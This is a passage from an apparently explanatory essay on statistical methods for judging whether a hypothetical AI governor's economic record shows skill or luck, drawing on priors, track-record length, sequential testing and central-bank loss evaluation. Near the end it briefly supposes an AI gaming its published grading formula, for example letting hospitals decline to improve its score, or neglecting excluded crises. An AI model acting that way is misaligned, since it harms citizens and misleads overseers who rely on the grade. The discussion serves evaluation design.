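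Neither version proves that the leaders caused the growth, because countries do not choose leaders at random. The model also attributes to leaders any growth due to finance ministers or central banks, since it has no separate role for them. Emílio Médici, for example, ranks eighth because of Brazil's boom in the early 1970s, which people often credit to his finance minister. The growth figures may also be wrong, and Easterly and Pennings found that using other data sources often changes which leaders stand out.

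### The six-year case

The invented AI governor led similar countries by 2 points a year for six years. Leaving country effects aside and using the simulation's values, the weight on its record is

*w* = 1.5² / (1.5² + 5²/6) ≈ 0.35.

The best estimate of the AI's effect is therefore 0.35 × 2, or about 0.7 points a year, with a 95 percent interval of about −1.7 to 3.1. The AI has roughly a 72 percent chance of being better than an average leader and a 14 percent chance of having contributed the full 2 points or more. To stand out by Easterly and Pennings's standard after six years, it would need a lead of about 6.8 points a year.

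The earlier calculations for this country assumed that its yearly gap with similar countries had a standard deviation of 3 points. Using 3 instead of 5 raises the weight to 0.6 and the estimate to 1.2 points, with an interval from −0.7 to 3.1. The standard deviation also affects the looser promotion rule, which widens the AI's authority after any lead of 2 points or more. With a standard deviation of 5 points, an AI that adds nothing would pass about 16 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent at 3 points.

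The weight and the estimate also depend on the type of country. Easterly and Pennings's figures give a weight of 0.49 and an estimate of about 1.0 point for established democracies, compared with 0.31 and 0.6 for autocracies. We can therefore learn more about a governor from six years in an established democracy than from six years in an autocracy, even though leaders seem to differ less in democracies.

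Adding country effects changes the answer only a little. Suppose there are fifty years of data, 44 of them under eight earlier leaders. Then *k* is 0.54 and *w* falls to 0.33. The estimate for the AI is about 0.5 points if the country had already outgrown similar countries by 1 point a year under those leaders, and about 0.8 if it had lagged by 1 point.

All these estimates compare the AI with an average leader, not with a rival AI.

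### Whether human leaders are a fair guide to an AI

Shrinkage treats the AI as one more draw from the same distribution of human leaders as Khama and Cédras. That distribution is the evaluator's *prior*, or what they believe before seeing the record. But an AI could differ from human leaders far more than they differ from each other. It might make thousands of decisions a day that no president would have time for, or misunderstand something that every human politician knows.

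Berry and Fowler's account of selection strengthens this objection. The spread among human leaders comes from people who survived elections, party careers or struggles for power. Berry and Fowler warn that even if such leaders all performed equally well, replacing one with a random person could still make a large difference. An AI has not passed through the same selection, so the human spread may understate how well or badly it could govern. The spread could also be narrower for an AI than for people, for example if officials reviewed everything it did.

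The figures below show how the prior affects the six-year case when the noise stays at 5 points and only the assumed spread varies.

| Assumed spread of AI effects | Weight on the record | Estimated effect, in points a year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 points | 0.12 | 0.2 | −1.1 to 1.6 |
| 1.5 points (human leaders) | 0.35 | 0.7 | −1.7 to 3.1 |
| 3 points | 0.68 | 1.4 | −1.9 to 4.7 |
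| No prior at all | 1 | 2.0 | −2.0 to 6.0 |

The objection is right about the estimate, which ranges from 0.2 to 2.0 points depending on the prior. However, every interval includes zero, so the record does not prove skill. Someone who rejects the human prior can credit the AI with the full 2 points, but the true effect could then be anywhere from −2 to 6.

The prior's average matters at least as much as its spread. Easterly and Pennings set it at zero, which treats an unknown leader as average. Suppose an optimist expects an AI governor to add 2 points a year, a sceptic expects it to subtract 2, and both use the human spread of 1.5. After the same six years, the optimist's estimate is still 2.0 and the sceptic's is −0.6. Their disagreement has shrunk by only about a third, from 4 points to 2.6.

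Easterly and Pennings could estimate how much human leaders differ from one another because they had data on so many of them. Nobody could do the same for AI governors until many different ones had held office. Running one model in twenty countries would reduce the noise in its own record but reveal little about how much AI systems differ. Easterly and Pennings's newer intervals do not solve this problem, because they are reliable on average over a large group of leaders, and the first AI governor would not be part of such a group.

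The normal distribution is also a weakness because, with a spread of 1.5 points, it assigns almost no probability to an effect of −10 points a year. Anyone who believes an AI governor has even a 1 percent chance of wrecking the economy cannot use this prior. Six years of ordinary growth would do little to change that belief if the danger lies in rare events or in what the AI would do with more power.

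The spread among human leaders is still a reasonable prior for an AI that works through ordinary ministries under human checks, because the same institutions limit it. That prior becomes less suitable as the AI gains authority. Evaluators should write down their prior and their evidence for it before the AI takes office, and report how the grade changes under other priors that informed people hold. If a promotion depends on which prior they choose, the growth record does not justify it.

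## How many years would separate skill from luck?

The choice of prior matters less as the record grows, so people who disagree about an AI governor could agree to wait for more evidence. The length of the wait would depend mainly on how much the AI adds to growth and how noisy growth is.

### The years formula

Suppose evaluators subtract the growth of similar countries from that of the AI-governed country each year, then average the gaps over *n* years. Let *d* be the AI's true effect on yearly growth and *s* the standard deviation of the yearly noise in the gap. If the years are independent, the standard error of the average gap is *s*/√*n*.

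In the conventional test, the AI passes if the average gap is more than 1.96 standard errors above zero. An AI that adds nothing does this 2.5 percent of the time, and falls equally far below zero another 2.5 percent, which makes up the test's 5 percent error rate. An AI that adds *d* produces average gaps scattered around *d*. In a normal distribution, 80 percent of cases lie above a point 0.84 standard deviations below the centre. To pass 80 percent of the time, the AI's true effect must therefore be 0.84 standard errors above the pass mark, or 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors above zero:

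*d* = 2.80 × *s*/√*n*, and so *n* = 7.84 × (*s*/*d*)².

The 7.84 comes from the two error rates. Raising the power to 90 percent would increase this number to 10.5, and lowering the power to 50 percent would reduce it to 3.84. The ratio of noise to effect usually matters more, because it is squared. Halving the effect or doubling the noise makes the wait four times as long.

The table shows the years needed for three sizes of effect. The middle row uses the noise that Easterly and Pennings estimate for established democracies, and the top row uses a level close to their estimate for autocracies.

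| Yearly noise | AI adds 0.5 points a year | AI adds 1.5 points | AI adds 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 784 years | 87 years | 8 years |
| 2.62 points (established democracies) | 215 years | 24 years | 2 years |
| 2 points | 125 years | 14 years | just over 1 year |

Even in a stable democracy, it would take 24 years to distinguish an AI governor that adds 1.5 points, about one standard deviation among human leaders, from an average governor.

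A very large effect, good or bad, would show quickly. If an AI raised annual growth from 3 to 8 percent, the economy would be about a third larger after six years than it would otherwise have been, and yearly noise would soon be too small to explain the gap. If an AI in an established democracy has no lead in growth after four years, the 95 percent range for its effect runs from about −2.6 to 2.6 percentage points, which rules out a 5-point gain.

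The shortest waits in the table assume that evaluators already know from the country's earlier history how large the noise is. If evaluators have to estimate it from the AI's own record, the 8-year wait becomes about 10 years. The formula also accounts only for noise, not for shocks such as an oil boom.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to AI systems that write software, recommends the same kind of calculation before a team gives an agent more authority. The team should decide how large a difference in performance would justify the change, then gather enough observations to detect it. A coding agent might complete 784 tasks in a month, while a country produces one growth figure a year, although running the AI in many provinces would produce more. The guide also warns that teams need to revisit the question when the model version changes, and developers now replace their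 models within months.

### What lengthens the wait

Good and bad years tend to come in runs, so each new year partly repeats what the previous one showed. If the correlation between one year's noise and the next is *r*, and it fades steadily over longer gaps, the number of years needed rises by a factor of about

(1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*).

A correlation of 0.3 multiplies the wait by 1.3/0.7, or about 1.9. The 24 years for a 1.5-point effect in a democracy become 44, and the 87 years in the top row become 162. A negative correlation, which can occur if recessions usually lead to quick rebounds, shortens the wait.

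Comparing two AI systems also takes longer than comparing one with a stable average. If they govern similar countries and the noise in their outcomes is independent, the difference between them has twice the variance, so the comparison takes twice as many years.

Choosing the best of many candidates can also mistake luck for skill. Suppose twenty countries appoint different AI governors that all add nothing to growth, and after six years other governments want to copy the best one. The best of twenty independent scores is on average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. With the standard error of 1.2 points from the invented case, the winner would show a lead of about 2.3 points a year by luck alone.

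The inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates, to about 2.5 standard deviations for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. But trying another candidate can take very little effort. quinfer's *Backtesting and Validation*, a course text on testing investment rules, describes an analyst who combines a few choices of time window, weighting and trading day into 36 versions of one rule and reports only the best. An AI developer could try thousands of versions of its governor on past data before offering one to a government. Evaluators would need to know how many versions the developer tried and how similar they were, since twenty near-identical versions do not count as twenty independent attempts.

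One correction is to require stronger evidence by dividing the 5 percent error rate among the twenty candidates. This raises the threshold from 1.96 to 3.02 standard errors and the 7.84 in the formula to 14.9, which nearly doubles the number of years needed. According to quinfer's *Week 10*, Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2016) catalogued 316 published factors that supposedly predict stock returns and recommended a similar threshold of 3 standard errors instead of 2. *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) instead corrects a fund's record for the number of strategies its managers tried. The simplest remedy is to pick the winner and then judge it only on the years that follow, although this discards the record used to choose it.

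### What investors have learned

Investors have faced this problem for decades, with better data than any government has. Price Action Lab's *Track Record Length For Determining Fund Manager Skill* works through an example that the finance professor Kenneth French gave on a podcast. In it, a manager beats the market by an average of 5 percentage points a year, and that lead has a yearly volatility of 20 points. For the average lead to reach twice its standard error, the record must last (2 × 20/5)² = 64 years.

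Even 64 years may not be enough, because the calculation ignores statistical power, the chance of detecting skill that is really there. A manager who really is that good would have only about an even chance of reaching the mark by then, and an 80 percent chance would take about 125 years. But the example also assumes that the gap between the fund and the market is as volatile as the market itself. Most funds rise and fall with the market, so the gap is steadier. If its volatility were 10 points, the 64 years would fall to 16. Evaluators likewise subtract the growth of similar countries to remove the swings they share.

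French writes in *Five Things I Know about Investing* (2022) that chance usually dominates returns over three, five, ten and even 20 years. On the Rational Reminder podcast, he described an experiment in which he and Eugene Fama made 100,000 artificial 20-year histories, each from 240 months drawn at random from the US stock market's record for 1963 to 2016. Shares beat safe government bills on average in that record, so their true advantage in the experiment was positive, but they still did worse than bills in about 8 percent of the histories.

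Investors often measure skill by the *Sharpe ratio*, which is the average return above a safe investment divided by the standard deviation of those returns. It is the effect divided by the noise, the inverse of the ratio in the years formula. In López de Prado, in *The Sharp Razor*, slides on work with David Bailey, the *minimum track record length* is

*n* = 1 + [1 − *gS* + (*k* − 1)*S*²/4] × (*z* / (*S* − *S*\*))².

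Here *S* is the observed ratio per period, *S*\* is the benchmark to beat, and *z* is 1.645 for 95 percent confidence. The bracket adjusts for the shape of the returns. Skewness, *g*, is negative when the record combines steady gains with rare large losses. Kurtosis, *k*, is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme results are common. Negative skewness and high kurtosis lengthen the record needed, because a few good years are weaker evidence of skill in a fund that occasionally loses a great deal.

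López de Prado gives the example of a fund with two years of monthly returns and a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.458. If the returns were normally distributed, about 15 months of them would be enough to show that the fund's skill was above zero. But they have a skewness of −2.4 and a kurtosis of 10.2, which raises the requirement to about 35 months.

An AI governor could produce the same pattern by letting banks lend freely, which would raise growth in most years and occasionally cause a crisis. If its results were normally distributed, with a 2-point lead and 3 points of noise, it would take about 8 years to separate skill from luck. With the fund's skewness and kurtosis, it would take about 23, although the formula is only a rough guide with so few observations. The formula also can't account for a crisis that hasn't happened yet, because the measured skewness would look normal.

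*Sharpe Ratio Inference* (López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, 2026) restates these methods and lists five common errors. Analysts report Sharpe ratios without their statistical significance, assume that returns are independent and normally distributed, ignore statistical power, mistake a p-value for the probability that a manager has no skill, and fail to correct for selecting the best performers. The paper also gives a new formula that accounts for serial correlation and non-normal returns together.

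skills.sh's *Sharpe Ratio Non-IID Corrections*, a software guide that implements the new formulas, applies them to the same fund with a serial correlation of 0.2. The minimum record is now about 20 months, less than the 35 under the old formula. This is because the new version calculates the noise as it would be if the manager had no skill, and at a ratio of zero the terms for skewness and kurtosis disappear. The penalty for rare large losses appears in the power instead. Two years of data would detect a manager with a true monthly ratio of 0.5 only 59 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent if returns were normal and independent. Evaluators who looked only at the minimum length would miss this.

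The guide's example also shows why a p-value is not the probability that a good record came from luck. If one manager in ten is skilled, 43 percent of those who pass the test at the 5 percent level are unskilled. The same would be true of AI governors if good ones were equally rare and the test equally weak.

### Checking every year

All these calculations assume that evaluators test the record once, on a date they chose in advance. A government would see new growth figures every year and might promote the AI the first time it passed. Under the conventional test, an AI that adds nothing would have about a 14 percent chance of at least one significant result, good or bad, over five annual checks, 19 percent over ten and 25 percent over twenty. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes that, in general, ordinary confidence intervals are valid only when the sample size is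 fixed beforehand.

*Sequential testing* allows repeated checks without this inflation. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains the modern version as a game. A gambler starts with $1 and bets each year against the hypothesis that the AI adds nothing. If that hypothesis is true, the odds are fair and the gambler cannot expect to profit. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the $1 ever grows to $40 is then at most 1 in 40, or 2.5 percent, however often anyone checks. A government that promotes the AI only when the gambler has $40 therefore has the same protection against undeserved promotion as it would with the conventional test.

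For the invented country, with 3 points of noise, the gambler could bet that the AI adds 2 points a year. Each year's result then multiplies the money by

exp((2 × gap − 2) / 9),

which is how likely that year's gap would be if the AI added 2 points, divided by how likely it would be if the AI added nothing. A year in which the country leads by 5 points multiplies the money by 2.4, and a year in which it trails by 1 point multiplies it by 0.64. Six years with an average lead of 2 points turn $1 into only $3.80. At the same pace, the gambler would reach $40 in the seventeenth year.

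If the AI adds 2 points, it would have a 50 percent chance of earning promotion within about 15 years and an 80 percent chance within about 26. A single planned test would have 80 percent power after 18 years. Annual checks therefore promote some good governors earlier but take longer to reach the same power. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) notes that the test with annual checks is equivalent to the statistician Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test without the lower limit at which Wald's version stops and accepts that there is no effect.

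Evaluators can also publish a range for the AI's effect every year. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines a 95 percent *confidence sequence* as a series of ranges that has at least a 95 percent chance of containing the true value at every check. An ordinary 95 percent confidence interval has that chance for only one check, so the ranges in a confidence sequence have to be wider.

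The guarantee holds only if the bets are fair when the AI adds nothing. Serial correlation breaks this condition unless the odds account for it, because after one good year the gambler could profitably bet on another. Results that span several years cause a related problem. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) finds that simply multiplying the yearly results does not work for forecasts that look more than one period ahead. It describes how to fix this by changing the stopping rule or by reducing each result by a correction factor.

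A second gambler could bet that the AI is doing harm. If the government dismissed the AI once that gambler reached $10, it would dismiss at most 10 percent of AIs that had no effect, and would catch harmful ones sooner than with a $40 rule. Weber and Taneja's rules for their assistant have a similar asymmetry.

### How much proof to require

The conventional 5 percent error rate has no special justification in government. The test limits the chance of wrongly promoting an AI and treats holding it back as the safe default. But if the AI would add 1 percentage point a year to growth, holding it back for five years leaves the economy about 5 percent smaller, which in a poor country could mean worse hospitals and fewer schools.

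A Bayesian decision weighs both errors. Let *p* be the probability, given the record and the prior, that the AI would govern better than the alternative. Let *A* be the harm from trusting a poor governor and *B* the harm from holding back a good one. The expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *A* if the country promotes the AI and *p* × *B* if it does not. Promotion is therefore better when

*p* > *A* / (*A* + *B*).

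The AI needs a better than even chance of being the better governor if wrongly trusting it is as bad as wrongly rejecting it, and an 80 percent chance if wrongly trusting it is four times as bad. The table shows when an AI in an established democracy would reach each standard if its average lead stayed at 2 points a year. The calculation uses Easterly and Pennings's figures for such countries, ignores country effects, and starts by assuming that the AI is like an average leader.

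| Harm of wrongly trusting, relative to wrongly holding back | Probability required | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 1 |
| 4 times as bad | 80% | 4 |
| 9 times as bad | 90% | 6 |
| 19 times as bad | 95% | 9 |
| 99 times as bad | 99% | 14 |

The same record would pass the conventional test in the seventh year. A Bayesian government would therefore act before then if it considered wrongful trust up to about nine times as bad as wrongful delay, and later if it considered wrongful trust much worse than that.

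Acting early leads to more undeserved promotions. Under the 80 percent standard, an AI judged after four years needs a lead of about 1.8 points. An AI that adds nothing would reach that lead about 9 percent of the time, and one that adds 2 points would reach it about 57 percent of the time. After the same four years, they would pass the conventional test 2.5 percent and 33 percent of the time, respectively.

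A sceptic who starts out expecting the AI to reduce annual growth by 1 percentage point, with the same uncertainty, would put its chance of being better than an average leader at 73 percent after six years, rather than 90 percent. A government could also meet the 80 percent standard early by choosing an optimistic prior.

Drug regulators have begun to address the same problem. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), covers the use of Bayesian methods for a trial's main conclusion. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, explains that companies will have to state their criteria for success, justify their priors and calculate in advance how often the design would give wrong answers. A government could do the same for an AI by publishing its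 prior, its values for *A* and *B*, and the resulting error rates.

The formula for *p* treats every poor governor as equally harmful, although one that loses 0.1 points a year does far less harm than one that causes a collapse. It also treats the decision as final. If another year of data would settle the question, waiting may be better even when the AI already meets the standard.

The harm of wrongly trusting an AI depends above all on whether the country can reverse the decision. If ministers can take back control of the budget next year, a mistaken promotion may do little more harm than a mistaken delay, and a few good years could justify it. For a decision that removes this power, even the 99 percent standard may be too low. A country that widens the AI's authority in small, reversible steps can therefore accept weaker evidence for the early steps, but it should require stronger evidence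 for any step it cannot undo.

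## How can outside shocks be taken out of the grade?

Evaluators can detect an AI governor's effect sooner by removing noise whose cause they know, because the time needed is proportional to the variance of the noise. If oil prices explain a third of the variance in the yearly gap between the AI-governed country and similar countries, subtracting their effect cuts that time by a third. In an established democracy, the time needed to detect a 1.5-point effect would fall from 24 years to 16.

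### The informativeness principle

The economist Bengt Holmström worked out in 1979 which information belongs in such an adjustment. He was studying how an employer should pay a worker whose effort the employer cannot see. His *informativeness principle* holds that pay should depend on a signal whenever the signal provides information about effort that output alone does not. The same logic applies to judging skill. If the probability of the signal given the outcome is the same at every level of the governor's skill, evaluators can ignore the signal. Otherwise they should use it.

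A signal can pass this test even if the governor has no influence over it. An AI governor does not set the world oil price, and the price alone is not evidence of the governor's skill. But once we know that the oil exporter it governs grew by 5 percent, a high oil price makes it more likely that the governor was mediocre.

The same principle supports comparing a governor with its peers, because growth in similar countries carries information about the shocks they share. Evaluators remove the most noise when they subtract *β* points for each point by which the other countries' growth exceeds its usual level. Here *β* is the covariance between the governed country's growth and the others' growth, divided by the variance of the others' growth. In the earlier example of a state full of car factories, a boom added 2 points to national growth and 4 points to the state's, so *β* was 2. If *β* is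 below 0.5, subtracting the others' growth one for one adds more noise than it removes.

Suppose, in the six-year case, high oil prices added 1 point a year to the country's growth but did not affect growth in similar countries. Subtracting that point reduces the AI's lead from 2 points to 1. If oil prices also explain a third of the variance in the gap, the noise falls from 3 points to about 2.4, and the weight on the record rises from 0.6 to 0.69. The estimated effect drops from 1.2 points a year to 0.7, with a 95 percent interval from −0.9 to 2.3.

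This calculation assumes that evaluators know how much oil contributed and that the AI had no influence over it. Both conditions have been hard to meet in attempts to grade real governments.

### Growth under Democratic and Republican presidents

Between 1949 and 2013, the US economy grew by an average of 4.33 percent a year under Democratic presidents and 2.54 percent under Republicans. Blinder and Watson (2016), in *Presidents and the US Economy*, tried to explain this gap of 1.79 points. Of the 11,440 ways to assign seven Democratic and nine Republican labels to the 16 presidential terms, only 146 produce a larger gap, so it is unlikely to be chance. Democrats did not inherit stronger economies. Growth in the year before they took office averaged 1.94 percent, compared with 4.25 percent for Republicans. Professional forecasters, whose surveys began in 1968, expected almost the same first-year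 growth under both parties.

Blinder and Watson then measured how much of the gap came from outside shocks, in three steps:

1. Isolate the surprising part of each possible cause. For oil, they used the amount by which the price exceeded its highest level in the previous three years. For several other causes, they predicted the variable from past economic data and kept the prediction error.
2. Estimate how much each surprise changes growth in the same quarter and in later ones.
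3. Multiply these effects by the surprises that actually occurred under each party. The difference between the two averages is the part of the gap that the shock explains.

The table shows the results for shocks taken one at a time. The periods differ with the data available.

| Shock | Part of the gap explained, in points a year |
|---|---|
| Oil prices | 0.49 |
| Productivity, with Blinder and Watson's adjustment for the business cycle | 0.50 |
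| Productivity, with another economist's adjustment | 0.05 |
| Defence spending | 0.21 |
| European growth | 0.03 |
| Taxes | 0.01 |
| Monetary policy | −0.23 |

The shocks overlap, so their separate contributions do not add up to their combined effect. Together, oil, productivity and defence spending explain up to 56 percent of the gap since 1950. The gap since 1963 is only 1.18 points, of which oil explains 0.43, productivity 0.23 and European growth 0.15, or almost 70 percent in total.

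That leaves about 0.8 points unexplained in the longer period and 0.4 in the shorter one. Crediting presidents with this remainder would be a mistake, because it also includes chance and unmeasured shocks. The standard error of the original gap is more than 0.6 points. Blinder and Watson found no sign that fiscal or monetary policy favoured growth under Democrats.

The explained part is also fragile. The table shows that productivity's contribution depends almost entirely on how one adjusts for the business cycle. The oil result depends on the period, and between 1972 and 2004 the same measure of oil shocks favoured Republicans.

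Removing productivity growth from the grade is questionable because it may reflect many different policies, as Blinder and Watson note. A country that subtracted it from an AI governor's record might discard much of what it had appointed the AI to achieve.

### Distance to minimum loss

Subtracting the whole effect of a shock also discards the evidence of how well the government handled it. Barnichon and Mesters (2024), in *Evaluating Policy Institutions*, grade the handling instead. They start with a *loss function*, a formula that combines several outcomes into one score, where lower is better. Theirs adds the squared gap between inflation and its target to the squared gap between unemployment and its target.

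The paper illustrates the problem with two invented central bankers, Red and Blue. Both raise interest rates by 1.5 points for each point of excess inflation, and both face shocks that push up prices. Inflation is easier to control in Red's economy because a given slowdown in output lowers it much more than in Blue's. With the paper's numbers, Red's expected loss is 0.84 and Blue's is 0.96, so Red looks better.

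But Red could have lowered its loss to 0.80, its minimum, by reacting twice as strongly to inflation. Blue's loss of 0.9637 is barely above its minimum of 0.9615. The *distance to minimum loss* is the gap between the loss a policymaker's rule produces and the lowest loss possible in the same conditions. It is about 0.04 for Red and 0.002 for Blue, so Red is the worse policymaker even though its results are better.

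The economy in this example consists of a few known equations. Nobody has such equations for a real country, so Barnichon and Mesters estimate the distance from two kinds of evidence. The first is how inflation and unemployment usually respond to a *non-policy shock*, such as a jump in oil prices, given how the central bank usually reacts. The second is how they respond to a *policy shock*, a change in interest rates that was not a response to the economy. The second kind shows what a stronger or weaker reaction would have done.

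Suppose that after a typical oil shock, inflation is 2 points above target and unemployment 1 point above. The loss is 2² + 1² = 5. Suppose also that past policy shocks show that an extra 1-point rise in interest rates lowers inflation by 1 point and raises unemployment by half a point. If the central bank had raised rates by *t* points more after the oil shock, the loss would have been

(2 − *t*)² + (1 + 0.5*t*)².

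The loss is lowest, at 3.2, when *t* = 1.2, where inflation is 0.8 points and unemployment 1.6 points above target. The distance to minimum loss for oil shocks is therefore 5 − 3.2 = 1.8. The central bank is accountable for the 1.8, while the remaining 3.2 is bad luck that no interest rate policy could have offset.

A full grade requires repeating this for every kind of shock and adding the loss from erratic policy, since the best rule would produce no policy shocks. Barnichon and Mesters prove that these responses are enough to find the minimum loss in a large class of economic models. These models are linear, and in them a new policy rule affects the economy only through the path of policy it produces.

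### The Federal Reserve's record

Barnichon and Mesters applied the method to US monetary policy from 1879 to 2019, giving inflation and unemployment equal weight. They examined policy reactions to bank panics, government spending, energy prices, inflation expectations and productivity. The United States had no central bank before 1913, so for the earliest period they estimated what one could have achieved.

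Researchers cannot identify every shock, so the method gives a range for the avoidable loss. The lower figure counts only the identified shocks. The upper figure adds all of the loss that those shocks do not explain, on the assumption that better policy could have eliminated it. A zero in the last column means that the reactions needed no correction.

| Period | Actual loss | Avoidable loss | Average correction needed |
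|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Standard, 1879–1912 | 30.0 | 2.9 to 17.3 | 0.6 |
| Early Federal Reserve, 1913–1941 | 164.0 | 66.1 to 101 | 0.5 |
| Post-war, 1951–1984 | 18.4 | 3.1 to 11.0 | 0.7 |
| Modern, 1990–2019 | 6.5 | 0.5 to 2.6 | 0.2 |

The Federal Reserve's reactions to shocks were at first about as far from the best ones as those under the Gold Standard, when nobody was managing monetary policy. But the shocks after 1913 were much larger, so similar errors did far more damage, and judging by actual losses alone makes the Fed's creation look like a disaster. Its reactions clearly improved only in the last period.

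Barnichon and Mesters estimate that the early Federal Reserve's poor response to bank panics caused 27.7 units of avoidable loss, with a 68 percent interval from 11.5 to 67.4. Interest rates after a panic were much too high. For the modern period, which includes the crisis of 2007 to 2008, they estimate a loss of only 0.1, with an interval from 0 to 0.6. The Federal Reserve's largest error in the study came in the post-war decades, when it hardly reacted to rising inflation expectations.

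These intervals are narrower than the usual 95 percent ones. The economist David Romer praised the method when he discussed the paper at a conference, but he asked how uncertain the table's upper and lower figures are. That uncertainty matters because the modern period's upper figure of 2.6 is just below the Gold Standard's lower figure of 2.9. In *Discussion of "Evaluating Policy Institutions"* (2024), Romer values the work more as a first pass at a promising method than for its verdicts.

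### Limits of the method

Policy shocks are hard to find because central banks nearly always change interest rates in response to the economy. For 1913 to 1941, Barnichon and Mesters use five episodes that historians consider unusual. For the Gold Standard period, when gold backed the currency, they use large gold discoveries. If some of these episodes were responses to the economy, the estimates of what policy could have achieved are wrong.

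Random error also means that even a perfect governor would usually receive a positive estimate of avoidable loss, because that loss is a sum of squares and its estimate can't be negative.

Acting on such estimates can also be dangerous. In *Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics*, Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and Wolf (2026) studied a related method for choosing policy, which Barnichon and Mesters published in 2023. When interest rates appear to have little effect, the method produces huge recommended changes in them, and a small error in the estimate can make the result worse than doing nothing. In simulations based on US data, a cautious version of the method did about as well in the typical case and much better in the worst ones. For the actual US data, it made each correction about 30 percent smaller. A government that wants to correct its AI governor's reactions should likewise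 make only part of the estimated correction.

The linearity assumption means that a shock twice as large has twice the effect, and that a favourable shock has the opposite effect of a harmful one of the same size. Barnichon's own research with other colleagues, listed on the San Francisco Fed's page *Regis Barnichon*, contradicts this. Harmful financial shocks cause large and lasting damage, but favourable ones have little effect on output. Cuts in government spending also change output more than increases do. A best response that evaluators calculate from ordinary years could therefore be badly wrong in a crisis, when the grade matters most.

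Each of the four periods lasts about 30 years, but the intervals are still wide. More recently, *Policy evaluation with sufficient macro statistics* (Barnichon and Mesters, 2026) evaluated the European Central Bank over 25 years. Records this long also cover several heads of the central bank, so the grade applies to the institution. An AI governor might face one oil shock and no bank panics in six years.

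Romer raised the most serious limit for the six-year case, which is that the method measures how well policymakers offset shocks but does not measure how they affect averages. It therefore leaves out about a quarter of the actual loss in the post-war period, which came from average inflation being above 2 percent. It would also give an AI no credit for raising growth by 2 points every year. The distance to minimum loss can grade how steadily an AI governs, but grading its effect on average growth needs another comparison, such as one with similar places.

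### The choice of loss function

The grade also depends on how much weight each outcome gets, which data cannot determine. In the oil example, the central bank should have raised rates by 1.2 points more if inflation and unemployment count equally. If unemployment counts four times as much as inflation, the bank's reaction was the best possible and the distance is zero. If unemployment counts eight times as much, rates should have been about 0.7 points lower.

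The historical record is also ambiguous. The loss from inflation was 24.3 in the Gold Standard period and 0.7 in the modern period, but the losses from unemployment were 5.7 and 5.8. Someone who took the extreme view that only unemployment matters would see almost no difference between the two periods, but under any moderate weighting of inflation and unemployment, the modern period has the lowest actual loss.

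Congress did not instruct the Federal Reserve to pursue both stable prices and maximum employment until 1977, so the study judges its early leaders partly by a goal that nobody had set them. A country could avoid this with an AI governor by publishing the loss function in advance. As with the prior, it could also report how the grade changes under other reasonable loss functions. If a promotion depends on the exact weights in the loss function, the decision is about values, and elected officials should make it openly.

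An AI graded by a published formula may neglect whatever the formula leaves out. If the formula contains only inflation and unemployment, the AI could improve its score by letting hospitals decline.

### Shocks a governor prevents or invites

A government's own policies help cause many of the shocks that hit it. Romer points out that a collapsing economy helped cause the bank panics of the 1930s, and that poor policy was partly to blame for the collapse. The Federal Reserve, which was founded to lend to banks in trouble, then failed to do so. Treating these panics as outside shocks understates the damage the Federal Reserve did. The same applies to inflation expectations, which vary more when policy lets inflation swing widely.

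Blinder and Watson find it hard to separate oil shocks from policy. They note that the two Gulf Wars were matters of US foreign policy, and that some economists blame US monetary policy for helping to cause earlier oil shocks. In PBS's *Getting lucky*, Blinder admits that the line between policy and luck is fuzzy and cites the "long-lasting and severe" oil shocks that followed George W. Bush's invasion of Iraq. Removing the effect of those shocks from Bush's record would excuse him for any part of them that he caused.

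The method makes the opposite error when a government prevents shocks. Barnichon and Mesters give no figure for bank panics between 1951 and 1984. If panics became rare because of the bank regulation and deposit insurance of the 1930s, the governments that kept those policies in place get no credit under this method. It also can't distinguish a governor that prevents every panic from one that was lucky.

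Evaluators can correct part of this by separating a world event from the country's exposure to it. Suppose that when the AI takes office, a doubling of the oil price would reduce the country's output by 3 percent. The AI halves the country's dependence on oil, the price doubles, and output falls by only 1.5 percent. If evaluators add back the actual loss of 1.5 percent, the AI gets no credit for reducing the dependence. If they add back the 3 percent the country would have lost with its original dependence, the AI gets credit for the 1.5 percent it saved. If the AI had instead doubled the dependence, output would have fallen by 6 percent and evaluators would still add back only 3, so the other 3 would count against the AI.

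The adjustment for outside shocks should use the country's exposure to them on the day the AI took office. This works for a change in the world oil price, which a small country cannot influence, but not for a domestic bank panic or a war, because the governor affects whether those happen. For these events, evaluators have to examine the governor's precautions directly, for example by checking how much capital it required banks to hold.

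Choosing which shocks to subtract also changes the AI's incentives. It has less reason to prevent banking crises if it knows its grade excludes them.

### What a repeatable decision rule makes easier

In an earlier version of the paper, Barnichon and Mesters (2023) describe the ideal test of policymakers. Evaluators would give each policymaker the same goal, economy and sequence of shocks, then compare the losses. Barnichon and Mesters call this test infeasible, which is true for human central bankers. An AI governor would make part of it feasible, because evaluators can rerun its decisions.

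To find out how the AI reacts to oil prices, evaluators could give it the same quarterly briefing twice, with the oil price 20 percent higher in one copy. The difference between its two decisions is its reaction. By repeating this with other dates, shocks and sizes of shock, they could learn within days what takes decades to infer from a human institution's record. They could also test its reaction to shocks that haven't happened yet. If the AI gives different answers to identical briefings, the spread of those answers measures how erratic its policy is, and that erratic behavior also counts towards the avoidable loss.

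Evaluators can use the previous government's record to help estimate how the economy would respond, which the tests do not show. In the oil example, inflation under that government was 2 points above target and unemployment 1 point above after a shock. If tests show that the AI would raise rates by 1 point more than its predecessor, the expected result is inflation 1 point above target and unemployment 1.5 points above. The loss would be 3.25, only 0.05 above the minimum. Evaluators could therefore estimate this part of the AI's grade on its first day in office.

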